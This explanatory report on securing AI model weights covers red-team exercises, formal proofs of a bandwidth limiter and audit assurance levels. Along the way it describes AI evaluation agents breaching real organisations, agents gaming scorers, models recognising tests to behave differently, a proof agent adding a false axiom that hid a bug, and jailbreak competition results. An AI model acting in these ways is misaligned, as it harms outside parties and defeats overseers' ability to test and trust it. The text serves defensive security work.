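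The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires a comparable test of important financial firms at least every three years. The law calls these threat-led penetration tests because the attack must imitate the groups most likely to target that firm. The European Central Bank is the responsible authority for the largest banks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025).

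Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), a threat intelligence company from outside the firm studies the firm's likely attackers and proposes scenarios. A small control team inside the firm manages the test and picks at least three of the scenarios. The testers spend at least 12 weeks attacking the firm's live systems, trying to reach agreed objectives called flags. The staff who defend the firm, known as the blue team, don't know a test is under way. At least one test manager from the authority follows the whole process.

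At most one scenario in a bank's test may be based on a possible future threat instead of a known one. This limit keeps the test realistic, but an SL5 site should probably ignore it because the site is measured against an attacker who knows things that nobody has published.

If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a password or access to an internal network. This saves time. A bank's inner defences may be very weak even if its outer ones are excellent, and testers won't discover this if they spend all 12 weeks trying to get in.

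The Deutsche Bundesbank's *TIBER-DE* explains that a test under TIBER-EU, the central banks' framework on which these rules rest, counts as successful if everyone carried it out correctly, and that firms do not pass or fail. A test can therefore succeed even if the testers capture every flag, which gives the bank being tested less reason to choose easy scenarios. Under the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance, the final summary covers the flags the testers captured and missed, any detections and leg-ups, and the root causes of successful attacks. Under the European Central Bank's guidance for their own report, testers also list the methods that failed, so the tested bank can see which defences worked.

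The public learns very little under this arrangement. The authority attests that the test took place, but the regulation bars testers from disclosing results without permission. The American commission publishes the number of exercises that went badly, while the European rules do not provide for a similar count.

The supply of skilled people also limits how many tests are possible. The Dutch central bank developed the original TIBER framework in 2016 from a British one. In 2024 it added a lighter, voluntary version for smaller firms, with optional parts such as physical intrusion. About 50 firms could take this test, and ten tests had taken place so far in 2025, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Peer Review of the Netherlands* (2025). The central bank expects each of its test managers to prepare five to seven tests a year.

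### What an AI company can take from them

| Feature | Nuclear plants | European finance | AI site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | Three years | At least every three years | Much shorter, because the model and software change faster |
| Defenders | Know about the exercise | Don't know | Guards should know, for safety, but network staff should not |
| Attackers' strength | Set by the regulator | Set by intelligence on real groups | Set by the regulator, with extra access to imitate a state |
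| What they attack | The real site, with simulated weapons | Systems in use | The real site and network, but with decoy weights |
| Result made public | Number of failures | An attestation given to the firm | Number of failures, with details for the verifiers only |

Because some of the guards at an AI site may be armed, the guards should know that an exercise is possible, but they needn't know the day or the scenario. A controller at the site can warn them as the mock attack begins, which gives them no time to prepare.

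The European procedure is also too slow to copy unchanged. A firm has up to six months to submit the scope of its test. Intelligence work typically takes four weeks and the attack at least 12. The staff and testers then have up to ten weeks to write their reports and replay the attack together, and the firm has up to eight more to deliver a repair plan. That adds up to about 60 weeks, not counting the authority's approval time. By then the developer in the opening case might be protecting a different model on different software. A standing team with a permanent scope document could start the next exercise within weeks.

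### One exercise from threat to retest

Suppose the developer wants to know whether a foreign intelligence service could steal weights with the help of a bribed technician. The procedure below adapts the European rules to the site described earlier, where a Weight Enclave can send out at most 10,000 bits per second.

1. **Threat scenario.** An outside intelligence team decides what such a service could plausibly have: the technician's badge and account, the floor plan, and one unpublished flaw in the network software.
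2. **Authority and limits.** The board approves the exercise in writing. The document names the systems that the testers may attack, an end date, and three people who can each stop the exercise alone. It forbids real bribery and any attack on a supplier that has not agreed to take part.
3. **Containment.** The company puts a decoy weights file and a decoy 256-bit key in the enclave. Anything the testers get out goes to a machine that they can't connect to anything else. The real monitoring stays on, with two people who know about the exercise and can recognise an attack that isn't part of it.
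4. **Execution.** The testers attack for 12 weeks and report to the control team every week. If they are stuck in week four, they get an account inside the next layer.
5. **Independent scoring.** Referees who work for neither the testers nor the security department apply rules written before the exercise. They record whether the testers reached each objective, which alarms went off, and how long the staff took to respond.
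6. **Repair.** The company finds the root cause of each success, chooses a remedy, and gives one person the job and a deadline. The testers remove their tools and delete any passwords they captured.
7. **Retest.** Different testers repeat the attack and try variations of it. Repeating only the original attack would reward a company for blocking one path and leaving its neighbour open.

In 12 weeks, a thief using the line's full capacity could send out about 9 gigabytes, less than 1% of a 1-terabyte model. If more than that reaches the testers' machine over the network, the cap has failed. The decoy key is a much harder test because its 256 bits fit through the cap in a fraction of a second, so only the other defences can stop them.

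The Commission lets the head of the control team suspend a test that threatens data, equipment or important services. Testers must also have "kill switches" that end the attack when it leaves its scope or passes its end date. If the defenders discover the test early, the control team proposes a way to continue without revealing it to everyone else. These rules assume human testers who follow instructions, carry insurance, and lose their jobs if they attack the wrong company.

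### When the attacker is an AI

AI agents don't have those reasons for restraint, and in 2026 several tests of their hacking ability reached real organisations.

The most serious case was the incident that led OpenAI to slow its work. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

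Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. By then Anthropic had halted its external cybersecurity evaluations.

How long the break-ins took to come to light matters as much as the break-ins themselves. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked before OpenAI knew it was the attacker, and some of Anthropic's cases weren't disclosed for months. A company that tests dangerous abilities therefore needs an alarm at the test's boundary, monitored by people who aren't running the test. Any traffic to an undeclared address should stop the test automatically, without waiting for someone to decide whether it is serious.

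Misconfiguration is a common mistake, and a software setting that isolates a test can fail without any visible sign. Physical separation is safer because a software update can't reconnect an unplugged cable. Before each run, the testers can also have a harmless program inside the test environment try to contact a machine of theirs outside. If it succeeds, they cancel the run. This check takes minutes, and they should repeat it after every change to the environment.

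The scoring program also needs protection, because an agent that can read it may earn a high score without doing the task. It should run on a separate system that receives finished work over a one-way link, so that an agent inside the test can't inspect it. Separate runs shouldn't be able to exchange messages unless the testers want to measure cooperation.

An agent tested in strict isolation may do worse than it would outside, because a real attacker can look things up, buy tools and use other people's computers. Testers can make up some of the difference by copying manuals, software and parts of the web into the test environment. A low score in an environment without these resources provides little reassurance.

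A good simulation can also reveal misconduct without harming anyone. For example, testers can switch off a model's cybersecurity filters, give it a task in a simulated network that also contains companies outside its assignment, and count the runs in which it attacks those companies. This wouldn't show how often the released product, with its filters on, would do the same.

### Attacks on an AI system's safeguards

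Developers test the filters separately. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find one general method that would make a guarded version of Claude answer ten forbidden questions. None succeeded. Anthropic then opened a newer version to the public for about a week. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels of the challenge, at least one of them with a general method.

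Both results are old, and neither describes a current product. Together they show how quickly a clean record can end when a new group takes part, though the comparison isn't exact because the two groups faced different versions.

The security company Gray Swan ran a larger competition the same year, with support from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules across 44 situations, and more than 60,000 attempts worked, or about one in 30. Attackers can usually try again, and if attempts were independent, an attacker with that success rate would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

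### What failed attacks prove

If testers make 30 independent attempts to get past a defence and all of them fail, the true success rate may still be well above zero. If each attempt works with probability p, the chance that all 30 fail is (1 − p)^30. When p is 9.5%, that chance is 0.905^30, or about 5%. A higher success rate would make 30 failures even less likely, so 9.5% is the 95% upper confidence bound.

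| Failed attempts, with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

When every attempt fails, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, for larger numbers of attempts. One success raises the bound less than people might expect. If 29 of 30 attempts fail, it is about 15%, compared with 9.5% if all 30 fail.

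Whether a 1% success rate for attackers is acceptable depends on how often they can try. A gang that attacks the fence and fails will probably go to prison, so it gets one attempt. Someone who attacks a chatbot can make 300 attempts in an afternoon, which at a 1% success rate gives them a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A company can reduce that risk by detecting failed attempts and closing the accounts responsible, and an exercise should also measure how well it does this.

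The calculation also requires independent attempts. If three teams each try one idea ten times, they may have made closer to three independent attempts than 30, and with three the bound is 63%. AI agents that exchange messages during a test aren't independent either, so 1,000 of them don't count as 1,000 separate attempts. A company usually learns more by hiring a new team with different training than by paying the old one to continue.

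Failed red-team attacks, however many, put no upper limit on how often a stronger attacker would succeed. The Commission's minimum for an external team is a manager and two testers attacking for 12 weeks, or 36 person-weeks of work. If the 1,000 experts in the SL5 benchmark work for two years, they put in 104,000 person-weeks, almost 2,900 times as much, and some of them know about flaws that the testers don't.

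The best available answer to this is to give testers a leg-up. A company can't hire 1,000 spies, but it can start its testers with what those spies would eventually obtain. One exercise might start outside the fence, another with a valid account on the SL5 network, and a third with full control of one machine inside the Weight Enclave. Testers can then attack the innermost of RAND's eight layers without first breaking through the other seven. The results still depend on a guess about what a state could obtain, so the company should ask government intelligence staff to check it.

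### When to test again

Test results can become outdated as new flaws appear. If a flaw appears at a random moment and the company tests every three years, the next test is on average 18 months away. If each test has only a 50% chance of finding the flaw, finding it takes four and a half years on average. Testing every three months would reduce that average to four and a half months.

DORA testing takes place both at fixed intervals and after certain events. The Austrian financial regulator's guidance, *DORA* (FMA), lists tests at least once a year for critical systems, further tests after larger changes or incidents, and the threat-led test every three years. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar mixture for AI companies, with deep assessments at intervals, reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring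 of whatever changes fastest. It also recommends that each finding should list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. For instance, a red-team report could expire when the company replaces the firmware on the enclave's boundary.

If every "major change" triggers a test that might lose the company its approval, engineers have a reason to split a major change into ten minor ones. Tests on fixed dates catch the combined effect of those changes. But fixed dates alone are no better than event triggers alone, because a company can prepare for each test and do as it likes in between.

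| Target | Calendar | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Site and guards | Twice a year, on unannounced days | A new guard contractor, or building work near the Red Zone |
| Network | One long covert exercise a year, with short ones every three months | Any change to the enclave boundary |
| AI system's safeguards | Every month | A new model, filter or tool |
| Verification equipment | Every three months | A repaired tap, or a new type of accelerator |

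This schedule is only a suggestion, and few companies have the staff for it today. It also leaves out changes in the attackers, which a company may not notice. When someone releases an AI model that finds software flaws much faster than its predecessors, every earlier network test was run against a weaker attacker than the site now faces, even though nothing at the site has changed. The regulator could watch for such releases and order new tests at all covered sites at once.

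### Systems that recognise a test

Tests can also mislead when their subjects know about them, because security staff who expect an attack watch their screens more closely than usual. The Commission therefore requires bank tests to be covert and advises people to use code names.

Machines can be designed to do the same. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution until the test ended. The deception came out after researchers measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. A dishonest AI developer could similarly turn on its strictest filters only for requests from a testing institute.

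An AI model may distinguish tests from real use without anyone having programmed it to. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave several models a mixture of test transcripts and records of real use and asked which were which. Given a random pair with one of each, the best model could pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human readers. Recognising a test makes it possible for a model to behave differently in one, though it doesn't mean the model will. Newer models may be better at recognising tests.

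Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Only 60 of 300 clean results are then evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper bound on its rate of misconduct rises from 1% to about 4.9%. If it recognises every test, none of the 300 results is evidence of how it behaves in real use.

Testers can make tests harder for the model to recognise by building them from real work. In the opening case, the company could take a genuine research task, add an opportunity to copy a decoy key, and hide it among thousands of ordinary tasks, so that the model has no obvious sign that this one is different. The outside parties should choose when the test runs, so that the developer can't switch on extra filters for it. They can also compare the model's behaviour in tests with the logs of its normal work, much as the researchers compared results in the laboratory with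 results on the road.

For the most dangerous actions, it is safer to test the barriers than the model's intentions. Testers can take the model's place inside the enclave, with all its permissions, and try to get the decoy key out. If they fail, the company has some evidence that the barrier works, and this evidence doesn't depend on whether the model was pretending. It covers only the attacks the testers tried, but for small, well-defined parts of the barrier, formal proofs can cover the rest.

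## Keeping formal proofs valid as the system changes

A formal proof can show that the bandwidth cap holds for every possible sequence of messages, including ones nobody has thought of, while a thousand failed attacks show only that those attacks don't work. But the proof applies to a mathematical description of the device, and engineers keep changing the device. After each change, someone has to check that the description still matches the device and that the proof still holds.

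### A proof for the bandwidth cap

The cap limits how fast a thief could copy the weights. Ordinary traffic comes in bursts, so a practical rate limiter lets the enclave save some unused capacity. The limiter keeps an allowance of at most b bits, which grows by r bits per second and shrinks as data leaves. The company wants to prove that no more than b + rt bits can leave in any interval of t seconds. With r = 10,000 and b = 20,000, the limit is 620,000 bits in any minute.

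| Part | In this example |
|---|---|
| Specification: the property to prove | At most b + rt bits leave in any interval of t seconds |
| Model: the mathematical description of the system | The allowance grows at rate r but never past b. A message of n bits may leave only if the allowance is at least n, and the allowance then falls by n |
| Assumptions: what everyone takes as true without proof | All traffic passes through the limiter, its clock is accurate, and its chip computes correctly |
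| Proof: the argument from model to specification | The two paragraphs below, broken into much smaller steps |
| Checker: a program that tests the proof | It accepts a step only if the step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic |

The proof uses an invariant, a statement that stays true whatever the system does. The invariant here is that the allowance is between 0 and b. This is true at the start, when the allowance is b. Waiting can only raise the allowance, and the model caps it at b. Sending n bits lowers the allowance by n, but only when it is at least n, so it can't fall below 0. Nothing else changes the allowance.

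Over any interval of t seconds, the number of bits that left equals the allowance at the start, plus its gain, minus what remained at the end. The starting allowance was at most b, the gain was at most rt, and the remainder was at least 0, so the number of bits that left was at most b + rt.

A programmer can break this with one careless line. Suppose the device stores the allowance in a 16-bit counter, which holds values from 0 to 65,535 and wraps around at either end. The program subtracts the size of each message from the allowance and refuses the message if the result is below zero. With an allowance of 5,000 bits and a message of 8,000, the result should be −3,000, but the counter wraps around to 62,536. Because the counter can never hold a negative number, the limiter never refuses a message.

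The proof was correct for the whole numbers in the model, but the device uses 16-bit arithmetic. If the model had included that arithmetic, the checker would have rejected the step that subtracts n from the allowance. The fix is to compare the message with the allowance before subtracting.

The clock can cause a similar failure. Suppose the device adds 10,000 bits once per second instead of adding them gradually. Someone could send 20,000 bits just before the addition and 10,000 just after it. That is 30,000 bits in a hundredth of a second, when the specification allows 20,100. Lowering the maximum allowance to 10,000 fixes this.

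Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe finding an overflow of this kind while proving the correctness of xv6, a small operating system from MIT, on a detailed model of the hardware. xv6 counted how many names each file had but didn't check whether the count had grown too large. With enough names the count became negative, and removing a name then crashed the system.

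### What seL4's proofs cost and assume

The best evidence on large proofs comes from seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the core program that controls memory and what every other program can access. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built seL4, reports that the original had 8,700 lines of C and that the proof covered 7,500 of them. The proof was 200,000 lines long. Design, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years.

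The developers attributed about 20 of those years to the proof, including nine for reusable tools and methods. They expected a similar proof for another kernel to take six. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on seL4, uses a narrower count of about 12 person-years. It puts the cost at $350 per line, or about $3 million, and calls this too expensive for most systems.

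The proof uncovered 144 defects in the C code, beyond the 16 already found through student projects and work on a version for another processor. According to the seL4 project, since 2009 nobody has found a case where the verified code fails to meet its specification, though people have found small defects in every kind of unverified code around it, including the start-up code. These are the developers' own figures, but both kinds of code come from the same team and product, so the proof probably explains much of the difference.

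seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what still has to be true for the proofs to apply. Several of these assumptions would be difficult to meet on an AI server.

| Assumption | Difficulty on an AI server |
|---|---|
| Only the processor accesses memory directly, or other devices that do so behave properly | Accelerators, network cards and disks all access memory directly |
| The hardware works as described and nobody has tampered with it | This depends on supplier checks and sealed racks |
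| About 1,200 lines of start-up code work correctly | Measured boot identifies this code but doesn't show that it is correct |
| Secrets leak only through channels in the model | The model leaves out timing, which programs can use to signal one another |

The seL4 project also reports defects in its multicore versions, which its proofs did not cover. AI servers have dozens of cores, so it would make sense to run seL4 on a small, single-core device at the enclave's boundary and protect the large servers inside by other means.

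### What happens when someone changes the code

Klein and Kolanski (2021) report in *Proof Robustness in the seL4 verification* that the proof had grown to a million lines by 2021. It covered more processors and more properties, including security. The kernel kept changing too, and in the developers' early experience, the effort a change required varied considerably.

| Change to seL4 | Work to update the proof |
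|---|---|
| A new command that runs several existing ones together | Less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, memory tables and separate address spaces | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to answer a message | About one person-year |

The last of these was a fairly small feature, but it broke rules that many other parts of the proof relied on. Creating a permission had previously required meeting a long list of conditions, and now the kernel created permissions on the fly. A reply in the seL4 forum thread *L4v CRefine Failures Caused by Kernel Code Modifications* explains that proofs usually follow the structure of the code very closely, so any structural change to the code affects the proof. Gerwin Klein (2015) wrote on the project's mailing list that predicting how much work re-proof would take was "a bit of a black art", though the team had been able to keep up.

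Even a change of settings can break a proof. Suppose an engineer raises the rate limiter's maximum allowance from 20,000 to 60,000 bits without changing the program. Adding 10,000 to a full allowance now gives 70,000, which a 16-bit counter stores as 4,464. The checker rejects the old proof at this step. The limiter doesn't leak, because the error only lowers the allowance, but it would slow traffic unnecessarily. A failed check means that the old proof no longer works, but the device may still be safe.

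Some of the rechecking is automatic. seL4's *Pull Requests* forbids merging a change to verified code until the proof works again. After a tool removes everything that doesn't apply to the verified versions, one test compares the source from before and after the change. If the two are identical, the proof is unaffected. Otherwise the reviewers can run the existing proof on the new code, and if it fails, someone has to repair the proof. Klein and Kolanski add that the system records which version of the proof belongs to which version of the code. Without this record, a company could by mistake present a proof that is valid only for an older version of its program.

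Engineers can also design software so that changes invalidate less of the proof. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that in studies of the seL4 proofs, the length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the length of the statement. If ten statements of ten lines each can replace one of 100 lines, their proofs would total about a tenth of the length, not counting the proof that the pieces fit together. A change to one piece would then leave the other nine proofs valid.

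Proofs of new properties also have to fit with existing proofs. seL4's developers at first thought it infeasible to prove that programs can't signal through timing. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes a later attempt that kept its model separate from the existing proofs, to avoid disturbing a million lines of proof written without timing in mind.

### How Common Criteria handles a changed product

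*Verification and seL4* (Heiser, 2019) explains that certification is an independent check that the proof or other assurance work was done correctly. Under Common Criteria, the main international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, a certificate covers one version of a product. When the developer changes the product, they write an impact analysis comparing the new version with the certified one. If the certification body agrees that the changes are minor, it extends the certificate to the new version. If the changes are major, a laboratory has to evaluate the product again, though it can reuse earlier results that still apply.

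When someone finds a security flaw, the repaired version has no certificate until the process is complete, so a customer may have to choose between a certified product with a known flaw and a safer one without a certificate. A machine-checked proof reduces the delay for the part it covers, because rerunning the checker doesn't require anyone to judge whether a change is minor. People still have to judge changes to the proof's assumptions, such as a new processor.

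A Common Criteria certificate also doesn't imply a proof of the code. The highest of the scheme's seven levels requires formal work on the design, but even that level doesn't require a proof that the finished program follows the design. In 2009 seL4's developers cited a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for certification at the second-highest level. At that rate, certifying a program of seL4's size would cost $87 million, far more than their proof had cost.

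### Proofs written by AI

If AI can write and repair proofs, much of this work could disappear. The most detailed evidence so far comes from Kaashoek and Zeldovich, who used AI agents to prove properties of xv6's 6,657 lines of code in 102 days. The proof is 1.6 million lines long, or about 240 lines per line of code, compared with about 19 for seL4's original C code. Length matters less than it used to, because the checker verifies the proof and people don't have to read it.

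The projects aren't directly comparable. seL4's developers had to invent many of their methods, and they later proved that one program can't learn another's secrets through the channels in their model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have not proved this for xv6. They also had to do much of the thinking themselves. Their instructions to the agents totaled about three times the length of their paper, and they found the agents poor at inventing useful concepts and at reasoning about programs that run at the same time.

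Their results on maintenance are more impressive. The proof covers the exact bytes of the compiled program, so even a small change to the source moves addresses throughout the program and breaks many steps of the proof. Few human experts would agree to repair such a proof every week, but the agents repaired it within several hours each time. The two researchers had also worried that a fix for a file system bug might break something else, and the proof gave them the confidence to adopt it.

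Changes to specifications remained slow. When the researchers strengthened the guarantees of one part of the system, they often had to revise many other parts, and each attempt could take about an hour. Some agents worked for days without getting closer to a proof, because nobody had yet understood the problem well enough to state it. In three cases, finding a design that worked took three attempts. AI has therefore reduced the effort needed for routine repairs much more than the effort needed for a change like seL4's single-use permissions.

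*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) goes further and claims that AI makes machine-checked proof essential to productivity, not just affordable. That conclusion comes from its author's own project. At the *AViD Workshop 2026*, Adam Chlipala of MIT argued more cautiously that cheaper proofs could help eliminate flaws in software and hardware.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

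The xv6 project also shows how a proof can pass the checker and still be nearly worthless. An agent that couldn't prove one function correct changed the code and added an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. This hid a bug that the agent hadn't noticed. A bad axiom can make anything provable. For example, multiplying both sides of the axiom 0 = 1 by the number of bits the limiter has sent shows that this number is 0, so the checker will accept that the limiter has never sent anything.

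In another case the theorem's statement was empty. The agents had proved that files survive a power failure, but the theorem assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. One agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, which the researchers hadn't read in full. They learned of the problem only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

Human experts make the same kind of mistake. The xv6 proof relied on an official model of the RISC-V processor, and that model contained an error that let one core restore memory access that another core had just withdrawn. Kaashoek and Zeldovich reported the error and supplied a fix. They also ran small test programs on a real circuit board and two simulated machines, then checked that their model allowed every result they saw.

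The limiter's specification could also mislead a company. It covers one limiter, but the cap has to hold for all the enclaves together. It also counts only the bits inside messages. Suppose a limiter sends ten messages per second, and software in the enclave can choose among 1,000 possible sending times for each. Each choice carries about ten bits, so the timing can carry out another 100 bits per second that the specification doesn't count and that inspecting the messages wouldn't reveal.

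Formal methods can prove the absence only of vulnerabilities that violate the specification, and only while the proof's assumptions hold. American politicians may expect more than this. A presentation by Shull (2026) quotes the Senate Armed Services Committee, which wrote that formal methods can "prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities" and told the Secretary of Defense to develop a strategy.

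In the opening case, the model that the limiter is supposed to contain may also write the developer's proofs. If the model can't alter the checker, the specification or the list of axioms, it can get a false claim accepted only if the checker has a flaw, and a second checker written by a different team makes that less likely. The model could still write code that meets the specification but does something harmful that the specification doesn't mention, so people need to control the statement being proved much more tightly than the proof. A change to the limiter could go through these steps, which combine seL4's rules with the lessons from xv6.

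1. The engineer submits the new program with a repaired proof, which an AI may have written.
2. A separate machine builds the program and checks the whole proof again. It rejects the change if anyone has added an axiom or skipped a step.
3. If the specification or the assumptions differ at all from the last version, two people who understand them must approve the difference, and the outside parties get a copy.
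4. Testers measure the real device, because no proof can show that its clock and chip behave as the model assumes.
5. The custodians add the hash of the finished program to the key server's list of approved software.

The limiter contains no secrets, so a rival government could take copies of the code and proof and check them with its own proof checker. If the proof covers the exact compiled program, as it does for xv6, the rival can compare that program's hash with the one in an attestation report. A match would be good evidence that the limiter had loaded the proven program, but not that every cable ran through the limiter.

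### How much of an AI system can have a proof

The think tank IFP says leading AI labs can have codebases of up to billions of lines. At seL4's $350 per line, proving a billion lines would cost $350 billion. Even if AI made the proofs much cheaper, a company would still have to write all the specifications. It therefore has to limit proofs to the parts where a flaw would do the most harm and a clear specification is possible.

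| Part | What people can prove today | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | The program computes the published algorithm | Whether someone will find a way to break the algorithm |
| Isolation, access rules and logging | Programs can't change one another's memory, no export happens without two approvals, and no key is released before a log entry exists | Faulty hardware, dishonest approvers, false log entries |
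| Parts of compilers and inference code | The compiled program does what the source code says, or one operation computes the stated formula | Most accelerator software and its drivers |
| Small neural networks | No small change to a particular image alters the network's answer | Larger changes, and other images |
| Broad behaviour of large models | No known proof | Whether the model is honest, harmless or loyal |

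The proofs in the first two rows are already practical. *Proof Engineering* (Klein, 2016) lists verified encryption software, compilers and file systems, but notes that such projects took years or decades of work. Mozilla has shipped verified cryptographic code in Firefox since 2017. For the developer in the opening case, the best candidates for proof are the limiter, the program that counts approvals, and the part of the key server that waits for a log entry before releasing a key.

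Compilers translate source code into instructions for a chip, and a faulty one can introduce errors into a correct program. CompCert, a verified C compiler, has about 6,000 lines of compiler code and 32,000 lines of correctness proof, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). Researchers used about six years of processor time trying to make it produce wrong code, and found none of the errors that competing compilers had in the same part of the compiler. But CompCert compiles for ordinary processors, not AI accelerators.

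Developers usually test software for training models instead of proving it correct. In *Numbat*, Tran (2026) compares a new training system with a widely used one, from single operations up to whole training runs. Tran points out that a faulty run rarely crashes and more often produces a slightly worse model. Agreement with another system is useful evidence of correctness, but both systems could have the same error.

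Proofs about small networks work by following ranges of numbers instead of single ones. Suppose a network answers "yes" when 2x − 3y is positive, where x is between 0.4 and 0.6 and y is between 0.1 and 0.2. The smallest possible value is 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2, so the answer is "yes" for all the infinitely many inputs in those ranges. The method becomes less precise in larger networks. If one layer computes x − x, for example, the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2, although the true answer is always 0. After many layers, the range can be too wide to prove anything.

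*TorchLean* (2026) lets a proof checker confirm claims of this kind for small networks that read handwritten digits. The proof covers the network as the checker represents it but not the software that runs on the accelerator, so it doesn't guarantee what the accelerator will compute.

RAND published a study of these questions on 4 June 2026. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a public discussion page based on the study, the study is about whether formal methods could meaningfully secure AI infrastructure. In a separate report, RAND recommends formal methods for the most critical components of its secure data centres, and verified protocols for passing data between parts of a site. That design avoids most of the problem of keeping proofs valid because its software is fixed. The developer in the opening case could use this approach only at the boundary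 of its enclaves.

### The dispute over "guaranteed safe" AI

Some researchers want guarantees about what an AI system does in the world, as well as about the software around it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof or another quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. The world model doesn't have to be complete, but where the effects are uncertain, it should allow for more possibilities than will occur.

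The strongest argument for this approach is that a guarantee covers every situation in the world model, whatever the AI's intentions. Tests cover only the situations that someone tried, and a model may behave well because it recognises the test. People also wouldn't have to understand how the AI works, because the AI could search for a plan and a proof, and a much simpler program would check them. A useful guarantee is plausible for an AI that controls a data centre's cooling, for example, because engineers have good models of heat and water, and "no rack exceeds 40°C" is a clear specification.

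Critics answer that the dangers people fear most are much harder to specify than those of a cooling system. Suppose the specification is that no reply may help anyone build a weapon. Whether a paragraph about chemistry helps depends on what the reader already knows, and ten replies that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. Nobody knows how to write this as a formula. A ban on all chemistry would be easy to write, but it would make the model much less useful, like a limiter that meets its specification by sending nothing.

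Modelling the world may be harder still. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that mathematical proofs concern symbols, and that for something as complex as human biology nobody can write an adequate model or measure the starting conditions. Allowing for extra possibilities doesn't solve this, because if the model assumes that a reader might do anything after reading a message, no message is provably safe. If it instead assumes that readers behave sensibly, the guarantee depends on that assumption. If a verifier proves that the chance of harm is below one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important, the company can't claim an overall risk much below 1%.

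Defenders can use several world models and accept only plans that are safe in all of them. This helps if the models have different flaws, but they may share the same ones. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate prediction doesn't by itself make a world model safe, because errors at any stage can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. An AI that searches thousands of plans for one that passes the check also tends to find the places where the model is wrong.

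Since 2024, AI agents have become much better at writing proofs, which supports the part of the proposal that seemed to require the most resources, but there has been no comparable advance in defining harm or modelling people. INL, a US national laboratory, held a workshop on a narrower goal in August 2026. Its *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) suggests that formal methods could provide guaranteed boundaries on AI systems. This seems more promising, because a boundary can have a short specification even when the system inside it can't.

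The developer in the opening case could still use part of the larger proposal. When its model writes a program for the Weight Enclave, the developer could refuse to run the program without a proof that it sends data only through the limiter. But no one knows how to write a specification that would rule out the model deliberately reporting a false result from an experiment.

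## Auditing compliance and renewing or withdrawing approval

Someone has to inspect the site in person, because a proof about the rate limiter doesn't show that every cable runs through it. An auditor compares what the company does with what the requirements demand. Someone else then decides whether covered models may run there, and for how long. No law yet requires developers to get this kind of approval, but researchers have worked out in some detail how an audit could support it.

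### Four levels of confidence

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence each audit provides. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels assume that significant investment starts soon.

| | AAL-1, limited | AAL-2, moderate | AAL-3, high | AAL-4, very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
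| Access | Queries to the model with its filters on and off, a few internal documents | Test logs, computing records, safety documents, staff in several departments | Any system, person or decision, including weights and training data | The same for several teams, plus visits at short notice |
| Methods | Run the auditor's own tests, interview key staff | Repeat some of the company's tests, check that the tested model is the one in use | Monitor training and use automatically, review major decisions as they happen | Use attestation and tamper-evident logs, take hardware samples apart, attack the checks themselves |
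| What it can miss | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | Undeclared training runs, sophisticated fraud | Tampered monitoring equipment or chips, collusion | Entirely new tricks, unknown flaws in cryptography |
| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as of January 2026 | Possible now | Early to mid-2026 | Perhaps early 2027 | Perhaps late 2027 |

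To check the bandwidth cap, an AAL-1 auditor might read the company's report on its last test, and an AAL-2 auditor would repeat the test. At AAL-3, the auditor would keep its own counter on the line all year. At AAL-4, a second team would try to defeat the counter, and inspectors would arrive at short notice to look for a cable that bypasses it.

An AAL measures confidence, not security, so an AAL-4 audit could establish that a site reaches only SL2. The rival government in the opening case needs a high level on both scales. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-4 as "treaty-grade" and suggest it may be needed to verify a US-China agreement.

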